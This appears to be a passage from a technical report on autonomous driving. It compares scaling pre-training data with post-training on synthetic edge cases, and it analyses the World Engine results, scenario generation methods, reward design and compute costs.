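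Zheng and colleagues conclude that adding targeted examples is more efficient than expanding the whole dataset. The table includes no run that expanded the whole dataset, but their overall scaling law allows a rough comparison. Its exponent is 0.188, so quadrupling the entire dataset should lower the average error by about 23%. The two scenario types improved by a similar amount when only their own examples were quadrupled, while quadrupling everything would have taken 6 million extra demonstrations. The law describes the average over all scenarios, and the two selected types might respond differently, but the difference in added data is so large that the conclusion should hold even if the estimate is well off.

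A developer still has to find the examples. Two million demonstrations cover about 15,000 hours, so the merge occurred roughly once every 23 hours and the lane change once every three hours. At that rate, a fleet has to drive about 45,000 hours to find another 2,000 merges. Selecting only the merges saves storage, labelling and training time, which are the main costs for a carmaker whose customers are driving anyway. The method is much harder to use for an event that happens once in 2,000 hours, because collecting 2,000 examples would take 4 million hours of driving.

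Evidence also suggests that adding general driving data can help with situations missing from the training data altogether. Zheng and colleagues removed two scenario types from training: steering around an obstacle on a highway, and waiting to turn. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations had larger errors in these scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on. At 2 million demonstrations, the gap had mostly closed, and the model did better in the highway scenario than in some it had trained on. The team attributes this to the model combining two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles. Many rare scenarios may call for similar combinations of skills. Ordinary driving data gives a model less to build on when a scenario contains something with no common counterpart, such as a vehicle sliding sideways across the lane.

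Choosing which recordings to train on also helps with nuPlan's data. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided the training recordings by city and ran small pilot experiments to estimate how quickly extra clips from each city improve the driving score. Their method, MOSAIC, then repeatedly adds a clip from whichever city has the largest estimated gain at that point. It matched the result of training on all the data while using 42% fewer clips. The team measured the overall EPDMS on navtest, where dangerous situations are scarce, so the saving may be different for rare scenarios. The result does show that the value of another hour of driving in a city such as Las Vegas depends on how many hours from that city the model has already trained on.

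### Changing how the model learns from the data

The returns to data also depend on the training objective. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained large driving models that start from networks pre-trained on images and text. In ordinary imitation, such a model processes entire camera images but is trained only to match a short list of positions, which the team calls a "supervision deficit". They added a second task, predicting camera images, and trained the model on a weighted sum of the two errors. The car's software skips image prediction on the road because driving doesn't require it.

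The largest dataset in this study had 70 million frames from more than a million clips, with extra safety-critical events. Li and colleagues report that predicting images helped more as the amount of data grew, and that extra data alone could not make up for leaving out image prediction. This matters for rare scenarios because an image from an uneventful drive contains a lot of information about how other vehicles move, even when the human driver just kept going.

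The test used 100 challenging scenarios, so it addresses this report's question more directly than a general average would. But it was open-loop, and one additional collision raises the collision rate by a percentage point. The team had also enriched the training data with dangerous events, so the results don't show what recordings with those events at their natural frequency would achieve.

In the same study, Li and colleagues compared several ways of turning the network's internal state into a path. A more complex method often did better on small datasets, but a simpler one did best on the largest. A ranking from a benchmark the size of nuPlan may therefore not hold for a company with a thousand times as much data.

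KE:SAI's small model outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, which shows how much the training method can matter. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, while NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 curated hours, 44 times as much. KE:SAI thinks NVIDIA probably selected those hours from more than a million. With an exponent of 0.3, 44 times the data should remove about two thirds of the error above the floor. Other differences between the two models evidently outweighed that advantage.

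Much of KE:SAI's method is designed to prevent shortcuts. Since most driving is uneventful, a model given its current speed can predict its future speed quite well from that alone. A model that relies on this shortcut brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. More recordings of the same kind don't correct this, because the shortcut works in nearly all of them. KE:SAI therefore first trains the network to perceive the scene, and adds the vehicle's speed only in a second stage. A third stage adds points along the planned route, but omits them from 75% of the training examples. KE:SAI calls this third stage "posttraining", but it consists of imitating ordinary recordings and involves no synthetic edge cases.

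At its natural frequency, the once-in-2,000-hours event would appear on average 0.9 times in 1,800 hours, so the small model is very unlikely to have won by seeing more rare events. The comparison measures overall driving in AlpaSim, and the small model's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped. The comparison also doesn't show that NVIDIA's additional data was useless, because nobody has trained KE:SAI's model on 80,000 hours.

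### Do the gains stop or only slow down?

Apart from *World Engine*, discussed later, no scaling study published by autumn 2026 seems to track rare scenarios separately as pre-training data grows. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports separate AlpaSim scores for complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but it compares different kinds of additional data, including random recordings, real rare scenes and synthetic ones, rather than increasing amounts. Some of its collision rates are 0% and 12.5%, which suggests that each category contains only a few scenes.

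Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked more closely at near-collisions. They trained map-based imitation models on increasing numbers of nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Closed-loop results improved up to about 20,000 scenes and then flattened. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read from the network's internal activations where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the network got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions it still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected the prediction inside the network, the plan they decoded from it became safer.

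This is the most direct evidence that more ordinary data can leave a dangerous weakness in place, but the amounts of data were small. Twenty thousand nine-second scenes are 50 hours of driving, and the full training set had only about 90,000 scenes after the team removed those with traffic lights or overpasses. A reinforcement-learning model in the same study trained on at most 10,000 scenes and had far fewer collisions. For this kind of failure, the training signal may matter more than the recordings.

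Three of these studies report a plateau or slowdown in closed-loop driving gains as training data grew. Jeon and colleagues found it at about 50 hours of data and Naumann and colleagues at 256 hours. In ONE-Drive's closed-loop test, safety gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. These points are so far apart that they more likely reflect the particular networks, simulators and imitation objectives than a lack of further useful information in driving data. Waymo's failure counts were still falling with a far larger dataset and reactive traffic.

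More pre-training data probably keeps improving performance in rare scenarios, though at a slowing rate, as long as the model grows with the data and the training discourages shortcuts. The evidence is indirect, and it is stronger for situations that combine familiar elements than for truly unusual ones. Adding data also offers little help to a company without a large fleet. If an event occurs once in 2,000 hours, going from 40 examples to 400 takes another 720,000 hours of driving, more than Waymo used in its entire study.

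## How does post-training on synthetic edge cases work?

Post-training on synthetic edge cases starts from recordings that the developer already has. *World Engine* describes a complete pipeline, from finding the base model's failures to updating the model. Suppose the recordings contain a cut-in like the earlier example, in which the human driver eases off the accelerator.

### Finding scenes where the model fails

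The team first runs the base model on every scene in its training recordings. As in NAVSIM, the model plans one path from the real camera images, and the other road users repeat their recorded motion. A simple simulator checks the path using only a map and boxes around the road users. If the ego vehicle hits something or leaves the road, the team flags the scene. In the cut-in, the model plans to hold speed, and two seconds later the ego vehicle's box overlaps the merging car's.

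The base model had already trained on these scenes and still failed in about a tenth of them, which fits the earlier point that imitation hardly penalises a small collision. But the search doesn't flag a model that clears the merging car by only 20 centimetres. It also misses failures that would develop only after several decisions, because it checks a single plan from a position that the human driver reached.

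### Rebuilding the scene

Next, the team rebuilds the cut-in with 3D Gaussian Splatting, using the recording from three seconds before the key moment to eight seconds after it, at ten frames a second. If the recording car covered less than 50 metres in that time, the team extends the clip where it can, because a car that barely moves records the street from too few angles.

Each blob has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. To render a pixel, the software blends the blobs along the line of sight from front to back. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the pixel's colour, which leaves 20% for whatever lies behind them. An optimiser adjusts all the blobs until the rendered images and distances match the recorded images and lidar measurements.

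The team keeps the blobs of each moving object separate from the background, so the software can remove the merging car or send it along a different path, then render what the eight cameras would have recorded. Rendering takes about half a second per planning step, while running the driving model takes almost four seconds.

### Changing what the other drivers do

A behaviour world model then generates new movements for the road users. It is a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic data in small steps. In training, it learns to recover recorded traffic from copies with random amounts of noise added to each vehicle's position at each moment. To generate a new scene, the software fixes the parts it needs to keep, such as each vehicle's past positions and its goal a few seconds ahead. The rest starts as noise, which the model gradually turns into paths connecting the past positions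 to the goals. Different noise produces different paths, so the same starting scene can lead to a hesitant merge or an aggressive one.

The team generates variants in two ways. One, "scenario copy", keeps the cut-in and varies the details. The software selects the vehicles within about ten metres, including the ego vehicle, shifts each one's goal by up to a metre in a random direction, and generates new paths. The merging car may then change lanes slightly later or end up slightly closer.

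"Intent attack" creates a new conflict by moving a nearby vehicle's goal to within a metre or two of the ego vehicle's goal. The software picks this vehicle from those closest to the ego vehicle, for example the nearest three. A truck that stayed in its lane in the recording now heads for nearly the same spot as the ego vehicle, and the behaviour world model generates the truck's motion.

While removing the noise, the software also pushes overlapping vehicles apart, smooths abrupt accelerations and pulls stray vehicles back towards the nearest lane. A controller that respects a car's physical limits then follows each path, which corrects movements that no real car could make. The team discards a variant if a collision is already unavoidable at the start or if any vehicle leaves the drivable area. It keeps generating variants of the scene until it has, for example, ten usable ones or has failed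 30 times in a row.

### Scoring the model's driving

The model now drives through the variants, with newly rendered camera images at every step, and a reward formula scores its driving:

reward = collision gate × road gate × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

This reward is almost the same as the PDM Score, whose collision and drivable-area terms serve here as the two gates. One small difference is that the time-to-collision term requires a margin of 1.0 second instead of 0.9. The training objective sums the reward over the steps of a drive, but scoring a whole drive at once is enough to show how the formula works.

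| What the model does in the cut-in | Gates | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eases off early and follows the merging car | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Holds its speed and runs into the merging car | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds its speed and narrowly avoids a collision | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Stays stationary throughout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

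In the first row, the weighted average is (3.5 + 5 + 2) / 12. In the second, the collision gate cancels the credit for progress and comfort. The last two rows have the same score because progress and safety margin have equal weight. The team reports that this helped keep the model from stopping indefinitely or speeding through near misses.

Because of the gates, the reward distinguishes poorly between better and worse outcomes in emergencies. An at-fault collision with a moving road user scores 0 at any speed, so braking from 50 to 10 km/h before the impact doesn't raise the score. The collision gate also doesn't penalize crashes that aren't the ego vehicle's fault under the rules. For example, if the merging car drives into the side of an ego vehicle that is keeping to its own lane, away from any intersection, the gate stays at 1, although the time-to-collision term will probably drop to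 0.

Post-training optimises a reward very similar to the benchmark score, whereas pre-training only teaches the model to match human paths. The benchmark therefore favours post-training to some extent.

### Updating the model without losing ordinary driving

Most moments in a dangerous scene are uneventful, so the team keeps only the hard frames, in which the model crashes, leaves the road, nearly does either, or drives very differently from a human. The 5,340 flagged scenes yielded a post-training set of 31,508 frames, or about six per scene.

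Training on these frames alone could damage the model's ordinary driving, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The objective includes a penalty to limit this. Training maximises the average, over many drives τ, of

R(τ) − λ Σₜ KL(π(·|oₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|oₜ))

R(τ) is the total reward for the drive, oₜ is the camera input at step *t*, π is the model in training and π_ref is the base model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities differ from the base model's and is zero when they are identical. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

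For a single decision, the ideal solution gives each candidate path a new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ). Suppose that in the cut-in the base model holds its speed with a probability of 90% and eases off with a probability of 10%, and that λ is 0.2. If holding speed earns a reward of 0 and easing off earns 0.88, the probability of easing off rises to 90%. On an empty road, where holding speed might score 0.95 and easing off 0.85, the probability of easing off only falls from 10% to 6%. The penalty allows a large change where the paths' rewards differ greatly and keeps the model close to its old behaviour elsewhere.

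The same penalty makes unfamiliar manoeuvres hard to learn. Suppose a sharp swerve is the only way to avoid a crash and has a reward of 0.9, but the base model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. With λ at 0.2, the ideal solution raises that probability to only 0.9%. Halving λ raises it to 45%, but also weakens the protection for everything else the model has learned.

The penalty keeps the model close to its old behaviour only in situations that appear in training. If every training example were a staged emergency, the penalty would not preserve how the model drives on a quiet street. The team therefore mixes the simulated drives with real recordings. For a production version built with the Chinese technology company Huawei, it combined one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones.

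These safeguards have only been shown to work for one round of post-training. When the team searched for the improved model's remaining failures and post-trained it again, the model tended to become unstable. The team suspects that a network with 58 million parameters is too small to learn further corrections without disturbing what it learned earlier.

### Aiming the danger at one model

An intent attack picks its vehicle at random, without considering how the driving model is likely to respond. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) instead design each attack against a particular model. They take an ordinary nuScenes scene and adjust another car's acceleration and steering until a collision becomes likely. Gradients make this search efficient because they show how each small change in the other car's motion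 would affect the outcome. For a camera-based model, however, the gradients would have to pass through the image-rendering software, which takes 1.4 GPU-hours to render a single clip.

The team gets around this by copying the part of the network that plans the path. A small trained adapter lets the copy work from a map and exact positions instead of images. The search can then steer the attacking car towards the copy's planned path, which the copy keeps updating. Further terms in the search objective keep the attacking car on the road, away from third parties and within realistic limits on acceleration and steering.

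On its own, such a search tends to find the same attack repeatedly, so the team sorts attacks into a grid by angle of approach and timing, and keeps the attack in each cell that comes closest to the ego vehicle. It then selects the closest attack in each grid for training. Producing 50 scenes takes about 30 GPU-hours of searching and 70 of rendering. The team estimates that a search that rendered every candidate would take 4,300 GPU-hours.

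In the attacks on the study's two public models, DiffusionDrive faced mostly cut-ins, while SparseDrive also faced head-on approaches and cars braking in front. This suggests that the method finds each model's particular weaknesses, but on ordinary test recordings, the copies of the models missed more than 40% of the real models' collisions. When the team rendered 50 attacks against each model, SparseDrive collided in 32 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26.

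A copy that never processes images also cannot reveal failures of vision. Seyam and colleagues argue that these are rarely the problem, because DiffusionDrive had detected the other car in 95.9% of its collisions on the NeuroNCAP test. Experiments by Jeon and colleagues agree with this: their map-based models received exact positions and still registered dangerous vehicles too late. But NeuroNCAP's threats are all vehicles, so the figure is weak evidence about pedestrians in the dark or unfamiliar objects. *World Engine* renders camera images throughout its simulated drives, so its pipeline could expose failures of vision as well as planning.

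### Writing the danger down as a specification

A developer can also start from a description in words, such as a car ahead braking suddenly. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to translate the description into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. One condition for sudden braking is that the car ahead starts to brake between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene and decelerates by more than 3.5 m/s² for a full second. Another is that the ego vehicle would hit the car ahead if it did not react.

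A program checks for errors, such as unknown terms or physically impossible speeds, and reports them to the language model, which gets up to three rounds to fix them. An optimiser then searches for a small change to an existing scene that satisfies all the conditions.

Each condition specifies the one road user that the software may move to satisfy it. Without this rule, the software could keep the ego vehicle safe by moving the attacking car out of the way, which would remove the danger. Zeng and colleagues therefore fix the attacker's path first, against an ego vehicle that does not react, and then compute the ego vehicle's response.

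The method produced a valid scenario in 71% of 400 attempts to generate cut-ins and sudden braking, according to checks that the team wrote separately from the specifications. A hand-written formula, with weights tuned for each scenario type, succeeded 57% of the time. When the team dropped the rule about who may move, the figure fell to 1%. At most 13% of attempts succeeded with turning traffic. The method produces only paths, so post-training a camera-based model on them would also require a renderer.

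### Reward or a computed path?

Post-training also needs a way to define good driving in the generated scene. *World Engine* uses a reward. The alternative is to compute a path that avoids the collision and train the model to imitate it.

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) generates each dangerous scenario together with a safe response. It picks a point 5 to 15 seconds ahead on the ego vehicle's recorded route and sends another car to arrive there at the same time. A path-planning algorithm then finds a path that swerves around the conflict and rejoins the route, or the software slows the ego vehicle to a stop before the conflict point. Seyam and colleagues keep the attacking car's path fixed and search for the ego vehicle's path with the most clearance. They reject an attack if no path stays at least four metres clear after a one-second reaction delay, which ruled out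 15% of their attacks.

A computed path is most useful when the model fails every attempt. If it hits the merging car each time in simulation, every attempt scores 0 under *World Engine*'s reward, so the scores can't guide training. A computed path provides an answer immediately, but it treats one response as correct when several may be equally safe. A reward can give all of them high scores, and training with one also gives the model practice in situations that its own mistakes create.

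The response that the model is trained to imitate also matters. Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes with three kinds of response and measured its collision rate on NeuroNCAP, which was 37.5% before post-training. Training on paths from a separate generative model lowered the rate to 34.3%, on maximum braking in every scene to 33.1%, and on computed escape paths to 30.8%. The small advantage over braking is unsurprising because stopping usually works in NeuroNCAP's scenes, which have one threatening vehicle and no cross traffic. Zeng and colleagues also report that the size of their gain depended on the following distance, in seconds, that they required of the response, and that the choice of scenario generator did not determine it.

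Computed paths can also start to swerve before the threat is visible, because the software calculates them using the attacking car's future movements. A model that imitates such a path learns to swerve for no apparent reason. Zeng and colleagues prevent this by keeping the ego vehicle on its original course until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. They count braking as observable when the car decelerates by more than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. Theocharous and colleagues instead start each swerve about 25 metres before the conflict point, whether or not the other car's intention is clear by then.

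Training with a reward avoids copying a path chosen in hindsight, but it doesn't fully remove the hindsight problem. The filter in *World Engine* rules out variants that begin with an unavoidable collision, but it doesn't ensure that a driver who reacts only to visible threats could avoid a later one. If the only way to escape is to brake before there is any sign of danger, the reward still favours braking early. Training on many such scenes could make a model timid, although the reward's progress term discourages this. *World Engine* also acknowledges that a hand-written reward may miss finer points of how people want a car to drive.

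### What generated scenes get wrong or leave out

*World Engine*'s search can only find types of failure that are present in the recordings, so it cannot flag or rebuild scenes with a road layout or kind of behaviour that the fleet has never come across. Theocharous and colleagues present their method partly as an answer to this limitation, since it inserts threats into ordinary scenes and does not need a recorded near miss. The attacks that Seyam and colleagues optimise do not need one either, nor do scenarios that start from a written description.

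Even so, these methods mostly rearrange familiar elements. *CriticalScenes* uses only vehicles as threats, and its training scenes involve either a crossing or a head-on conflict. Each scene by Seyam and colleagues has a single attacking vehicle and puts no pedestrians or cyclists in danger. Neither method would prepare a model for a load falling off a truck.

Rendering is a second limitation. When the ego vehicle moves away from its recorded path, its camera views must be rendered from positions that were never recorded, and visual errors appear. Moving other cars causes similar problems, because the front of a car recorded only from behind cannot be rendered reliably. To reduce these errors, Theocharous and colleagues choose cars recorded from suitable angles and repair the rendered images with a second network. They then check that detection software still recognises the inserted car,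 and remove remaining failures by eye. Of 259 candidate scenes, 188 passed.

This work takes considerable computing time. Theocharous and colleagues needed a median of 59 minutes to rebuild each source scene, though further variants took only about three minutes each. *World Engine* reports 11 hours for the post-training run, compared with 179 hours on eight GPUs for pre-training. If the 11 hours cover only the updates to the model, as the description suggests, the total computing time is much higher. At an hour per scene, rebuilding a few thousand scenes would take roughly as much computing time as the 1,400 GPU-hours of pre-training, or more.

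*World Engine* suggests that models that generate video could eventually improve the images. Seyam and colleagues already use one, but these models also make errors. Zeng and Dong's survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), describes generated scenes that drift or include invented details over long periods. It adds that better-looking images do not necessarily lead to safer driving in closed-loop tests.

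Some of a post-trained model's improvement may also come from adapting to a renderer's flaws. This could affect *World Engine*'s nuPlan results, because it uses the same rendering engine for post-training and closed-loop testing. The NeuroNCAP results of Seyam and colleagues and Theocharous and colleagues are less likely to have this problem, because their training images came from different software than NeuroNCAP's renderer.

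The third limitation is that generated manoeuvres can be physically possible but ones that drivers almost never make. In an intent attack, another driver heads for the exact spot that the ego vehicle is about to occupy. This happens occasionally on real roads but routinely in the generated scenes, and a model that learns to expect it may brake whenever a car drifts towards the lane marking. Real recordings and the KL penalty reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. *World Engine* also reports that its behaviour world model is less faithful for pedestrians and cyclists, so its dangerous scenes are least reliable for the road users most likely to be badly hurt in a collision.

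Checking that every danger is avoidable makes the scenes fairer, but can also make them too easy. In all 284 valid scenarios that Zeng and colleagues produced in their main comparison, the ego vehicle could avoid a collision by braking at no more than 2.0 m/s² after the reaction delay. Their specification defines hard braking as braking above 3.5 m/s². They can make the scenarios more demanding by changing one constant, but recordings with few near misses offer little guidance on what value to choose.

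## Which route did better when both were tested on nuPlan?

Post-training on synthetic edge cases did better in the one direct comparison found, the scaling experiment in *World Engine*. A model pre-trained on half of navtrain and then post-trained failed less often in rare scenes than a model pre-trained on all of it. The size of the advantage is far less certain, because the paper's claims that post-training is worth 10 or 14 times as much pre-training data come from extending a curve well beyond the largest dataset tested.

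### What the team measured

The team pre-trained the same 58.3-million-parameter network on shares of navtrain from 12.5% to 100%, or roughly 13,000 to 103,000 scenes. It measured each model's open-loop PDMS on common scenes and on the 288 rare scenes, and its closed-loop success rate on the same 288. It then took the model trained on half of navtrain and post-trained it on the 31,508 frames generated from its 5,340 failure scenes.

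| Measure | Base model (half of navtrain) | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, rare scenes, closed loop | 73.66% | 88.89% |
| PDMS, rare scenes, closed loop | 60.98 | 70.12 |
| Progress, rare scenes, closed loop | 46.71 | 47.66 |
| PDMS, rare scenes, open loop | 47.14 | 59.83 |
| PDMS, common scenes, open loop | 85.64 | 88.95 |

The success rate rose by 15.2 percentage points, so failures fell from 26.3% of the rare scenes to 11.1%, or from about 76 scenes to 32. The post-trained model also beat the one pre-trained on all of navtrain. *World Engine* describes the full set as "more than twice as much data", but it is exactly twice as much, since half of navtrain is 51,644 scenes. The paper plots the scores for the other data sizes without listing them, so it gives no exact margin over the full-navtrain model.

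This is a strong result for a developer who can't record more driving, because every post-training scene came from the same half of navtrain. However, *World Engine* doesn't state which recordings the team used to train the behaviour world model. nuPlan has object tracks for ten times as many hours as it has camera images, so the behaviour world model may have learned from real traffic that wasn't in the base model's training data.

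The post-trained model covered slightly more of the human driver's distance than the base model did, so it didn't get its higher success rate by standing still. But episodes end at a crash, so a model that crashes less would normally cover noticeably more distance at the same speed. The small gain suggests that the post-trained model may drive a little more cautiously. The closed-loop PDMS figures may also reflect this. If every failed episode scored zero, they would imply averages of 83 for the base model's successful episodes and 79 for the post-trained model's. Extra caution isn't necessarily a fault, because some of the newly passed scenes may require a careful driver to slow down.

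The 3.3-point gain on common scenes is more surprising, because the post-training targeted rare ones. Part of the gain probably comes from the reward, which resembles PDMS so closely that training on it should raise the score on any scenes. When the team applied the reward to ordinary recordings alone, the score on common scenes still rose by two points.

### Ten times as much data, or fourteen?

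The equivalent-data factor is how many times more pre-training data a developer would need to match a gain from post-training. The measurements in this experiment show that it is above 2. To estimate it, the team extrapolated its curve of success rate against data to the post-trained model's success rate. The text of *World Engine* gives a factor of about 10, as do the project's code page (OpenDriveLab's *WorldEngine*) and data page (OpenDriveLab's *WorldEngine*, 2026). The *World Engine* project page and a figure caption in the paper give about 14. The paper doesn't explain the difference or give the formula for the curve.

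There is very little evidence for choosing between a factor of 14 and a factor of 10. If the success rate rose by a fixed amount with every doubling of the data, that amount would be 4.0 percentage points for a factor of 14 and 4.6 for a factor of 10. The difference is equivalent to fewer than two of the 288 test scenes.

The shape of the curve has a much larger effect. Suppose the base model passes 212 scenes and the full-navtrain model passes 224, where 224 is an assumption chosen so that the simplest curve gives a factor between 10 and 14. The table shows how much data it would take to reach the post-trained model's 256 scenes under different curves through those two points.

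| Assumed curve | Data needed to match post-training |
|---|---|
| Success rises by 12 scenes with every doubling | 13 times |
| Failures follow a power law towards zero | 33 times |
| Failures follow a power law towards a floor of 5% | 55 times |
| Failures follow a power law towards a floor of 10% | about 580 times |
| Failures follow a power law towards a floor of 12% | no amount is enough |

The first curve can't hold indefinitely, since it reaches zero failures at about 80 times the data. The smaller models' scores help to choose between the curves, but each has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is more than the gain assumed from doubling the data. Even if the first curve were right, a difference of three scenes in the full-navtrain model's result would change the factor to 8 or 30, depending on the direction.

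*World Engine* reports that the gains on rare scenes were already levelling off within the measured range. If that continued, the estimate of 14 would be too low. Naumann and colleagues' work also suggests that 14 is too low, because their curve gave an over-optimistic forecast even though they extrapolated by a factor of four at most. *World Engine* extrapolated by a factor of seven, using a noisier measure. But the levelling off may also come from how the team set up the pre-training runs, in which case 14 would be too high.

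Nobody can settle this with nuPlan. Fourteen times half of navtrain is about 720,000 scenes, seven times the largest set tested. NAVSIM's filter got about 115,000 training and test scenes from nuPlan's 128 hours of camera recordings, so at the same rate 720,000 scenes would take roughly 800 hours. nuPlan has far less than that, but 100 cars could record it in a working day, and Naumann and colleagues trained on ten times as much. Needing fourteen times more data is therefore a serious obstacle for a university group but a modest one for a carmaker. A carmaker that already has 80,000 hours would have to spend much more to get fourteen times as much, but an experiment at nuPlan's scale can't establish that the multiple would be the same at that larger scale.

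### Could the gain be luck?

If the 288 scenes are independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/288 + p₂(1 − p₂)/288)

With p₁ = 0.7366 and p₂ = 0.8889, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the 15.2-point gain is about 9 to 21.5 points.

Both models drove the same scenes, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but this calculation treats them as if they had driven different ones. At best, if the post-trained model passed every scene that the base model passed, the interval would narrow to about 11 to 19 points. Overlap between scenes would widen it. If the scenes came in groups of three that always passed or failed together, there would be only 96 independent tests, and the interval would be about 4 to 26 points. Zero lies outside all three ranges, so the choice of test scenes alone is unlikely to have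 produced the gain.

These intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Two networks trained on the same data in a different random order will pass somewhat different scenes, and *World Engine* doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. If the success rate had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the first interval would widen to roughly 5 to 26 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would reach zero.

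Before the paper appeared, OpenDriveLab published a version of the same table, marked "Early stage", on its code page. Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how stable the numbers are.

| Model | Success rate, early table | Success rate, paper |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.61% | 73.66% |
| Full post-training | 88.89% | 88.89% |
| Intermediate variant, replayed traffic | 76.39% | 87.20% |
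| Intermediate variant, no behaviour world model | 85.07% | 77.96% |

The main comparison barely changed, but one intermediate variant gained 11 points and another lost 7. The team may have corrected its code, changed the training data or retrained the models. The two variants' scores shifted by half to two thirds of the gain in the main comparison, even though their names and descriptions stayed the same.

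The four full post-training scores that appear in both tables are identical to two decimal places, while every other row changed. The team seems to have rerun everything except its best model. If so, the main result depends on a single trained network, and the paper may compare models from different stages of the project. The base model's 73.66% is also slightly odd, because 212 passes out of 288 would be 73.61% and 213 would be 73.96%. It could be an average over several runs, which would make it more reliable, but the paper includes no explanation. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

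The other scores make pure luck less plausible. Open-loop PDMS on the rare scenes rose by 12.7 points, and the score on common scenes is an average over 12,146 scenes, so it hardly depends on which scenes happened to be chosen. But these scores come from the same trained model, so they can't rule out an unusually good training run.

### Did pre-training get a fair chance?

*World Engine* compares imitation on 103,000 scenes with imitation on 52,000 scenes followed by training with a reward. No model with more data was trained with the reward, so the experiment can't separate the value of synthetic scenes from the value of the reward at the larger data size. A full-navtrain model might also improve a lot with a reward, since Lu and colleagues cut failures sharply by adding one without any synthetic traffic. But some of *World Engine*'s evidence suggests otherwise, since applying the reward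 to real recordings of rare scenes left the half-navtrain model's success rate flat.

The network stayed the same size throughout. The scaling studies at Waymo and NVIDIA suggest enlarging the network along with the data, and a developer who collected 14 times as much driving would almost certainly do so. *World Engine* suggests that limited capacity may have destabilised a second round of post-training, and it could also have held back the models with more pre-training data.

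The curve also depends on how the team drew its subsets, which *World Engine* doesn't specify. Many navtrain scenes overlap. When the team rebuilt all of navtrain in 3D and merged overlapping clips, it got 12,862 reconstructions, or about one for every eight scenes. If the team picked scenes at random for the half-size set, that set would include at least one scene from most of these clips, and the other half of navtrain would mostly add near-copies. The curve would then flatten partly because the added scenes were repetitive, and the equivalent-data factor would come out too high. If the team picked whole drives instead, the full set would contain about twice as many different situations as the half-size set.

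Even the full navtrain set amounts to only about 14 hours of driving (103,288 scenes at half a second per starting point), so going from half the set to all of it adds only about seven hours. Because of NAVSIM's filter, the experiment compares post-training with a few more hours of fairly safe driving. This comparison is realistic for researchers who depend on public data, but a company would be choosing between post-training and thousands of hours of unfiltered recordings, some of which it could select for rare events.

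Post-training was also tested with only one amount of pre-training data. If it would add another 15 points to the full-navtrain model, the two routes complement each other and a developer should use both. If the gain shrinks as the base model improves, the factor of 10 or 14 applies only to developers with little data. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by an overlapping team, used a different method, mixing simulated scenes into training on navtrain. Its project page (OpenDriveLab, *Learning to Drive via Real-World Simulation at Scale*) reports that the gains from simulation persisted as the team varied the amount of real data. *World Engine*'s production system also improved after post-training, although its base model had learned from far more driving. Both results suggest that the gain wouldn't disappear with more data, but neither shows how large it would be on this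 benchmark.

The benchmark may also favour post-training because of how the 288 scenes were chosen and because the reward closely matches the score. These objections mostly affect the size of the advantage. To reverse the result, they would have to account for the whole gap between the post-trained model and one with twice its real data. Training the full-navtrain model with a reward too is the most likely way to close that gap. If it did, that would show that the reward produced much of the advantage, but not that more imitation data is the better route.

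### What the 11 hours leave out

According to the *World Engine* project page, post-training achieves its gains "at a fraction of the cost" of collecting more data. Pre-training took about 1,430 GPU-hours on eight GPUs. Post-training took 11 hours, or 88 GPU-hours if the team used the same eight GPUs, but that doesn't appear to include reconstructing the scenes in 3D or simulating driving in them.

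*World Engine* does not report how long it takes to rebuild a scene, but papers on other methods give a rough idea. *DriveSplat* (2025) reports 68 minutes on one GPU per driving scene, and more than 180 minutes for a competing method. *Instant NuRec*, which presents a faster reconstruction method from NVIDIA, says that earlier high-quality methods need "minutes to hours" of computing per clip. The number of clips is also uncertain. There would be 5,340 if none of the failure scenes overlapped, or about 670 after merging if they overlapped as much as navtrain scenes do on average. At 68 minutes each, rebuilding them would take between 760 and 6,050 GPU-hours.

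The compute needed to simulate the driving is easier to estimate. In the closed-loop test with reactive traffic, 288 four-second episodes took 3.4 GPU-hours, or about 42 seconds of GPU time each. At that rate, one drive through each of the 5,340 scenes would take about 60 GPU-hours, and ten variants of each would take about 630.

| Route | Extra computing, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Post-training, model updates only | 88 |
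| Post-training, with estimates for rebuilding and driving | 900 to 6,800 |
| Twice the pre-training data | about 1,400 |
| Fourteen times the pre-training data | about 18,600 |

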